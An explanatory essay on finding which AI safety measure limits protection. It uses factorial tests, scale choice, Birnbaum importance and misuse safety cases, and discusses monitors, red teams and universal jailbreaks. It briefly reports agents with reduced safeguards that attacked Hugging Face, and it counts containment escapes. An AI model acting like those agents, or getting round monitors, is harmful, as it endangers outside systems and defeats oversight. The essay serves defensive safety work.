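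A fixed wait may end before the safety work is finished. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone, so that the length of the wait depends on the work. One measure he proposes for these limits is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

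### Objections to buying time

A common objection to slowing down American companies is that Chinese ones will catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A rival that made its own advances would not slow down much, so Gan's model caps the delay to any capability at 12 months.

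Others suspect the companies' motives. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or training spending.

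A slowdown also has to be checkable. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But an auditor may be able to see that a chip is busy without being able to tell whether it is doing safety research. In a longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error is small compared with the 64% for capability research in their example, but larger than the 4% for other research. Such an audit could therefore enforce a cap on capability research much better than a minimum for safety research.

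The objection closest to Blackman's rule is that safety research may be limited by something other than time. Some critics think that none of the companies' current work could prevent the worst outcomes. If they are right, the research is limited by the lack of a workable idea, and three more months of the same work would add little. Supporters of pacing can reply that ideas also take time to find, but that is a reason to wait until the work succeeds, as in Pachocki's proposal, rather than for 90 days.

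### AI help and human review

AI systems can now do some safety research, so a developer can use computing power for work it once had to hire people to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap the researchers closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

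The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A million dollars would pay for about 55 such projects. If a researcher needs a week to set up and check each project, a team of five would take 11 weeks to get through them, and a second million would only add more projects to the queue.

The Decoder connects this problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week, and each task takes eight hours to do and two to check. They finish 400 tasks a week. If AI does all the tasks, the same people can check 2,000 a week, a fivefold gain. Making the AI faster after that adds nothing, as Blackman's rule predicts. If unfamiliar work took four hours to check, the gain would be only two and a half times.

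Anthropic says that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened at the company. Anthropic also writes that fixing software flaws became the slow step in cyber defence after Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones.

AI can also take over some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People or other tools would still have to find the rest. A model that checks a closely related model's work may also accept mistakes that it would have made itself, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice answers.

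The staff limit is easiest to see in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. According to IT之家, one system checks actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read about 50 of them. That is about one flag in 2,000, compared with one in five for the invented developer in the opening section.

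This doesn't prove that Anthropic has too few reviewers. If its software ranks the transcripts well, the worst cases will be among those 50, and reading more would reveal little. At an hour each, reading another 50 transcripts a week would take little more than one person's working time. So if Anthropic needs more human review, the obstacle is more likely to be finding people who can judge such transcripts than paying them.

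## How a developer can find out which measure is limiting

Before a developer hires scarce reviewers or moves computing power to monitoring, it can test whether either change would lower the risk. It can use much the same factorial experiment as the ecologists. The developer runs a large set of harmful attempts against four versions of its safety system: the current version, one with measure A improved, one with measure B improved, and one with both improved. The number of attempts that end in harm estimates the remaining risk for each version.

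### Testing four versions of the stack

The counts in this table are invented. Each version of the stack faces 1,000 attempts, and the table shows how many end in harm.

| Version of the stack | Single limitation | Serial limitation | Co-limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present stack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Better filter | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Better monitor | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 35 |

A developer that tests improvements only one at a time can't tell single limitation from serial limitation, because in both cases the better monitor halves the harm and the better filter does nothing. The last row shows the difference. Under single limitation, the better filter still does nothing after the monitor has improved. Under serial limitation, it then prevents 30 of the remaining 50 harms, so the developer should buy the monitor first and the filter next. Under co-limitation, either improvement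 helps on its own.

Real counts would also vary by chance. If each version faced its own random sample of 1,000 attempts, the drop from 100 to 70 would be about 2.4 times the typical chance variation, so the developer could be fairly sure that the filter helped. Measuring how the two improvements interact is harder. In the co-limitation column, the filter prevents 30 harms with the old monitor and 15 with the new one. That difference of 15 is no bigger than the typical chance variation, so the developer would need about four times as many attempts to distinguish it from chance. Replaying the same attempts against every version helps, because an unusually hard batch then raises all four counts.

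Ecologists have the same difficulty. *Nutrient Addition Dramatically Accelerates Microbial Community Succession* describes an experiment on ground in front of the Puca Glacier, where nitrogen and phosphorus appeared to co-limit the microbes. The experiment had too little statistical power to show whether each nutrient had an effect alone or only with the other.

The test is impractical for catastrophes. If one attempt in 100,000 ended in catastrophe, a developer would need 10 million attempts against each version to get counts as large as 100 and 50. The developer has to count something more common instead, such as escapes from containment, and assume that a fixed share of escapes would lead to catastrophe. That assumption fails if an improvement mainly stops clumsy escapes, which were unlikely to do much damage.

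### Why the scale matters

Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive and two independent layers each stop 90% of them. Either layer alone lets 10 requests through, and the two together let through only 1. The layers can seem to help or hinder each other, depending on what the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | No layers | Either layer alone | Both layers | How the effects combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
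| Requests stopped | 0 | 90 | 99 | Sub-additive, because 99 is less than 90 + 90 |
| Requests that get through | 100 | 10 | 1 | Exactly, because each layer divides the number by 10 |
| Average attempts for one success | 1 | 10 | 100 | Super-additive, because the gain of 99 exceeds 9 + 9 |

The layers are the same in every row. On the first scale, their effects could not have added up, because 90 plus 90 is 180 and there were only 100 requests to stop. The ecologists' labels therefore have no meaning for a safety stack until the tester states the scale.

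With growth, the bias is in the opposite direction. Dorado-García, Medina-Sánchez and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of Carbon and Phosphorus Co-Limitation in Bacterioplankton*, added carbon, phosphorus or both to water from two Mediterranean ecosystems. The bacteria's response to both nutrients together exceeded the sum of their responses to each alone. But this can happen even when neither nutrient makes the other more effective in proportional terms. Suppose the first nutrient always doubles growth and the second always raises it by half, whether they are added separately or together. Growth of 10 then becomes 20 with the first, 15 with the second and 30 with both, so the joint gain is 20, while the separate gains add up to only 15.

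If a better filter leaves the number of harms unchanged, its effect is zero on every scale, so the choice of scale doesn't change what single or serial limitation looks like. The choice matters when each measure reduces harms on its own and the developer wants to know whether the two work better together.

For budgeting, the number of harms prevented is usually more useful than the percentage reduction. In the co-limitation column of the earlier table, the better filter cuts harm by 30% with either monitor, but this prevents 30 harms with the original monitor and 15 with the better one. A developer that has already decided to buy the better monitor should ask whether preventing 15 harms is worth the filter's price.

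### Testing many levels

A four-version test has one dose and one starting point, so it can't reliably distinguish serial limitation from co-limitation. Held and Manhart make the same criticism of the ecologists' experiments. The earlier system of a filter and human reviewers follows Blackman's rule exactly, yet three tests of it give three different results. The table shows the number of accounts closed each day, which is a tenth of the number of flags or readings, whichever is smaller.

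| Starting point | Added in the test | Neither | More flags | More readings | Both | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flags, 1,000 readings | 1,000 flags, 1,000 readings | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Single limitation |
| 5,000 flags, 1,000 readings | 1,000 flags, 5,000 readings | 100 | 100 | 500 | 600 | Serial limitation |
| 5,000 flags, 5,000 readings | 1,000 flags, 1,000 readings | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | Simultaneous co-limitation |

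Held and Manhart propose testing many levels of each resource, as in the experiment with 64 water flea diets, even if that means repeating each test less often. A developer able to run 16,000 attempts could make 1,000 against each of 16 versions, covering four levels of each measure, instead of 4,000 against each of four versions.

The cost of testing rises quickly with the number of measures. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs $85 an attempt with the closed models it tested. At that price, 1,000 attempts against each of four versions would cost $340,000, and the same number against each of 16 versions would cost about $1.4 million. Five measures at four levels each make 1,024 versions, which would cost about $87 million to test. The developer would also have to build the improved measures before testing them.

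A developer can do some of this testing with a single run of the attempts. If every layer records its result without blocking anything, the developer can calculate afterwards how many attempts would have got past any combination of layers and settings. This works for filters and monitors that score each request separately, but not if an attacker would have changed tactics after being blocked or if extra flags would have delayed the reviewers.

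A developer can also weaken a measure and see whether the risk rises, which requires no new technology. If halving the number of readings leaves harm unchanged, reviewers weren't the limiting factor. If harm rises, adding readings may still not reduce it. At the corner of Blackman's curve, with 5,000 flags and 5,000 readings, removing readings lowers the number of closed accounts, but adding them doesn't raise it.

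Testing weakened versions can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards. A developer that plans to switch measures off one by one needs containment that doesn't depend on any of them.

A scan could also save money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a scan showed that half as much monitoring caught nearly as many harmful actions, the company could spend the savings on something else. A yes-or-no test of monitoring couldn't show this. Held, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations*, also treat limitation as a matter of degree, and they found co-limitation in the bacterium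 *E. coli* under common laboratory conditions. A developer would do better to estimate how much each measure limits protection than to look for a single limiting measure.

### Birnbaum's importance measure

Reliability engineers, who study how systems fail, have a standard way to make such estimates. Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed it in 1969, according to Rausand, in *Component Importance*. If pᵢ is the chance that component i works and h is the chance that the whole system works, the component's importance is

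∂h/∂pᵢ,

the change in the system's reliability for a small change in that component's reliability, with the others held constant. If the components fail independently, this equals the chance that the others are in a state where the system works only if component i does.

Suppose an attacker tries two routes once each. Route A has a filter that stops 90% of attempts and a monitor that stops 80%, and Route B has a single check that stops 95%. If all three fail independently, the chance that the attacker gets nothing is

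h = 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.931.

| Measure | Stops | Importance | Gain if it became perfect | Risk if it were switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B check | 95% | 0.98 | 4.9 points | 14.5 times as high |
| Route A filter | 90% | 0.19 | 1.9 points | 3.5 times as high |
| Route A monitor | 80% | 0.095 | 1.9 points | 2.1 times as high |

Raising the Route B check from 95% to 96% adds 0.98 percentage points to overall protection, about ten times as much as improving the Route A monitor by one point. The monitor is the weakest of the three measures but also the least important to improve, because the filter already stops most of what it would catch. Rausand derives the general rule that the least reliable component is the most important when every component has to work, and the most reliable is the most important when any one is enough.

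Under Blackman's strict rule, only one measure would have an importance above zero. Here all three do, though one is far ahead.

To turn importance into a marginal return, a developer multiplies it by the number of points a dollar buys. Suppose $1 million raises the Route B check by one point or the Route A filter by six. Spending it on the check adds 0.98 points of overall protection and spending it on the filter adds 1.14, so the filter is the better purchase despite its lower importance.

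A measure's importance also changes when other measures change. If the filter improved to 99%, the importance of the monitor behind it would fall from 0.095 to 0.0095.

The developer needs a miss rate for every measure to do the calculation, but not all the rates have to be precise. Rausand suggests starting with rough guesses, calculating each component's importance, and then collecting good data on the components that matter most. In this example, the developer should first check whether Route B stops 95% of attempts.

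The main weakness is the assumption that components fail independently. Rausand notes that Birnbaum's definition isn't usable when components fail for a common reason, as filters and monitors often do. Engineers sometimes avoid this problem by comparing the system's reliability when a component certainly works with its reliability when that component certainly fails. A developer can measure the second by switching the monitor off in a test. If the monitor catches only half of what the filter misses, it raises protection on Route A from 90% to 95%, rather than to the 98% expected if failures were independent. But this measures what the whole monitor contributes now, which may be very different from what the next million spent on it would add.

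### Safety cases and risk models

A safety case can also help a developer find the limiting measure if the case relies on the developer's safety measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, an argument that a model lacks the skill to cause a harm, from a control case, an argument that safety measures would prevent the harm. Only a control case requires the developer to establish how much protection the measures provide.

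*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical chatbot. The threat is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer only tells red team members when it would have banned them, then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a second red team estimates separately.

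The developer then turns time into risk. If novices make a attempts a year, a successful one does damage D on average, f(t) describes how long they are willing to spend and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safety measures lower p(t) by making each step take longer. The risk the chatbot adds is R with the protected chatbot minus R with no chatbot.

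An invented example shows how a developer could use such a model to compare two measures. A novice needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unprotected AI model, so the work would take 20 days. Getting past refusals and filters adds 30 days, and replacing banned accounts adds 10. The number of novices still willing to continue halves every 20 days.

| Version | Days needed | Novices who last that long |
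|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 20 | 50 |
| Present measures | 60 | 12.5 |
| Filters take twice as long to get past | 90 | 4.4 |
| Accounts take twice as long to replace | 70 | 8.8 |
| Both | 100 | 3.1 |

Both improvements help, separately and together, but that result follows from the model's assumption that the delays add up. Under this assumption, an extra day of delay deters the same number of people whichever measure causes it, so the developer should spend on whichever measure adds a day for the least money. Real novices might give up at the first ban or not care about bans. The two measures also interact because the filters find the suspicious requests that lead to bans, so the developer would have to repeat the main test after changing a filter.

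Clymer and colleagues also use their model to test how fast the developer has to respond. They simulate the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer any request. In their example, the risk passes the acceptable limit three months after the discovery, and the developer has committed to fixing such problems within one month. Responding within a week might prevent some harm, but a month is fast enough to keep the risk under the limit. If a novice could cause the harm in a few days, a month would be too slow, and response time could become the limiting factor.

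They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend cautious assumptions. Caution makes sense when the goal is to show that the total risk is low, but it can distort a comparison between measures. Suppose the developer assumes that attackers will get past its filters twice as fast as the red team did, but uses its best guess for bans. It will probably overstate the total risk, as intended, but the filters will also look weaker relative to bans than they are.

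Risk models for a whole field have similar uses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of adding safety measures when a model reaches a certain capability level, because nobody measures the risk and so nobody can tell how much the measures reduce it. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success. In seven of the nine, AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. All four factors contributed across the attacks, and none played the key role.

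These estimates concern where the risk comes from, and a developer would still have to estimate how far its own measures lower each factor. The estimates were also least certain for the factors that could matter most, as nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

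卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that in September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety documents for training, which should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. This could be a cheap way to find a limiting measure, since an outsider has less reason to defend the measures the team has already paid for. After a serious incident, researchers are also expected to run ablation experiments, removing one part of the training to see what changes. Removing two parts separately and then together would make this a factorial test.

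OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question when safety cases are suitable for risks that are uncertain and hard to model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) predicts that many quantitative methods from other industries will work poorly for AI but that some will transfer. One that might transfer is the safety integrity level, a target for how reliably a protective function must reduce risk. If a developer set such targets for its measures, the measure furthest below its target would be a good place to start looking for the limiting one.

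### What the tests can miss

Attackers keep adapting after a test ends. Suppose a better filter cuts a red team's successes from 100 to 70 in the first week, but the team is back to 95 after another month. If successes against the old filter stayed at 100, the better filter mostly just delayed successful attacks. The developer should give the red team as much time with each version as real attackers would have. It should also use a different team for each version, because a team that has beaten the first will find the second easier.

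Clymer and colleagues point out that once a model is released, many more people than the red team can look for jailbreaks, and those who find them may share them. They want the red team to keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy others on black markets. The limiting measure may change within weeks, so a developer that runs its factorial test once a year could be spending money on a measure that no longer limits protection.

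Testing measures one at a time is simpler, but it can't show whether a second layer adds coverage or repeats the first. Clymer and colleagues still have a good reason to test bans separately, since a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A developer that uses separate tests should also run at least a small test of the complete stack to check that the combined estimate is about right.

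The hardest problem is a threat that nobody listed, because every method here starts from a set of attempts, components or attack types and can find the limiting measure only for those. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on expert judgement that the chatbot can't substantially raise the risk except by helping novices in one particular way. If the experts are wrong, a developer could correctly identify its filter as the limiting measure, improve it, and leave most of the risk unchanged.

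A developer can roughly estimate this gap by comparing real incidents with the threats it had listed beforehand. If 6 of its last 20 incidents followed a path that wasn't on the list, even a perfect test of the listed threats would have covered only 70% of the 20. Paying people to look for new paths might then reduce the risk more than improving any of the measures it had tested.
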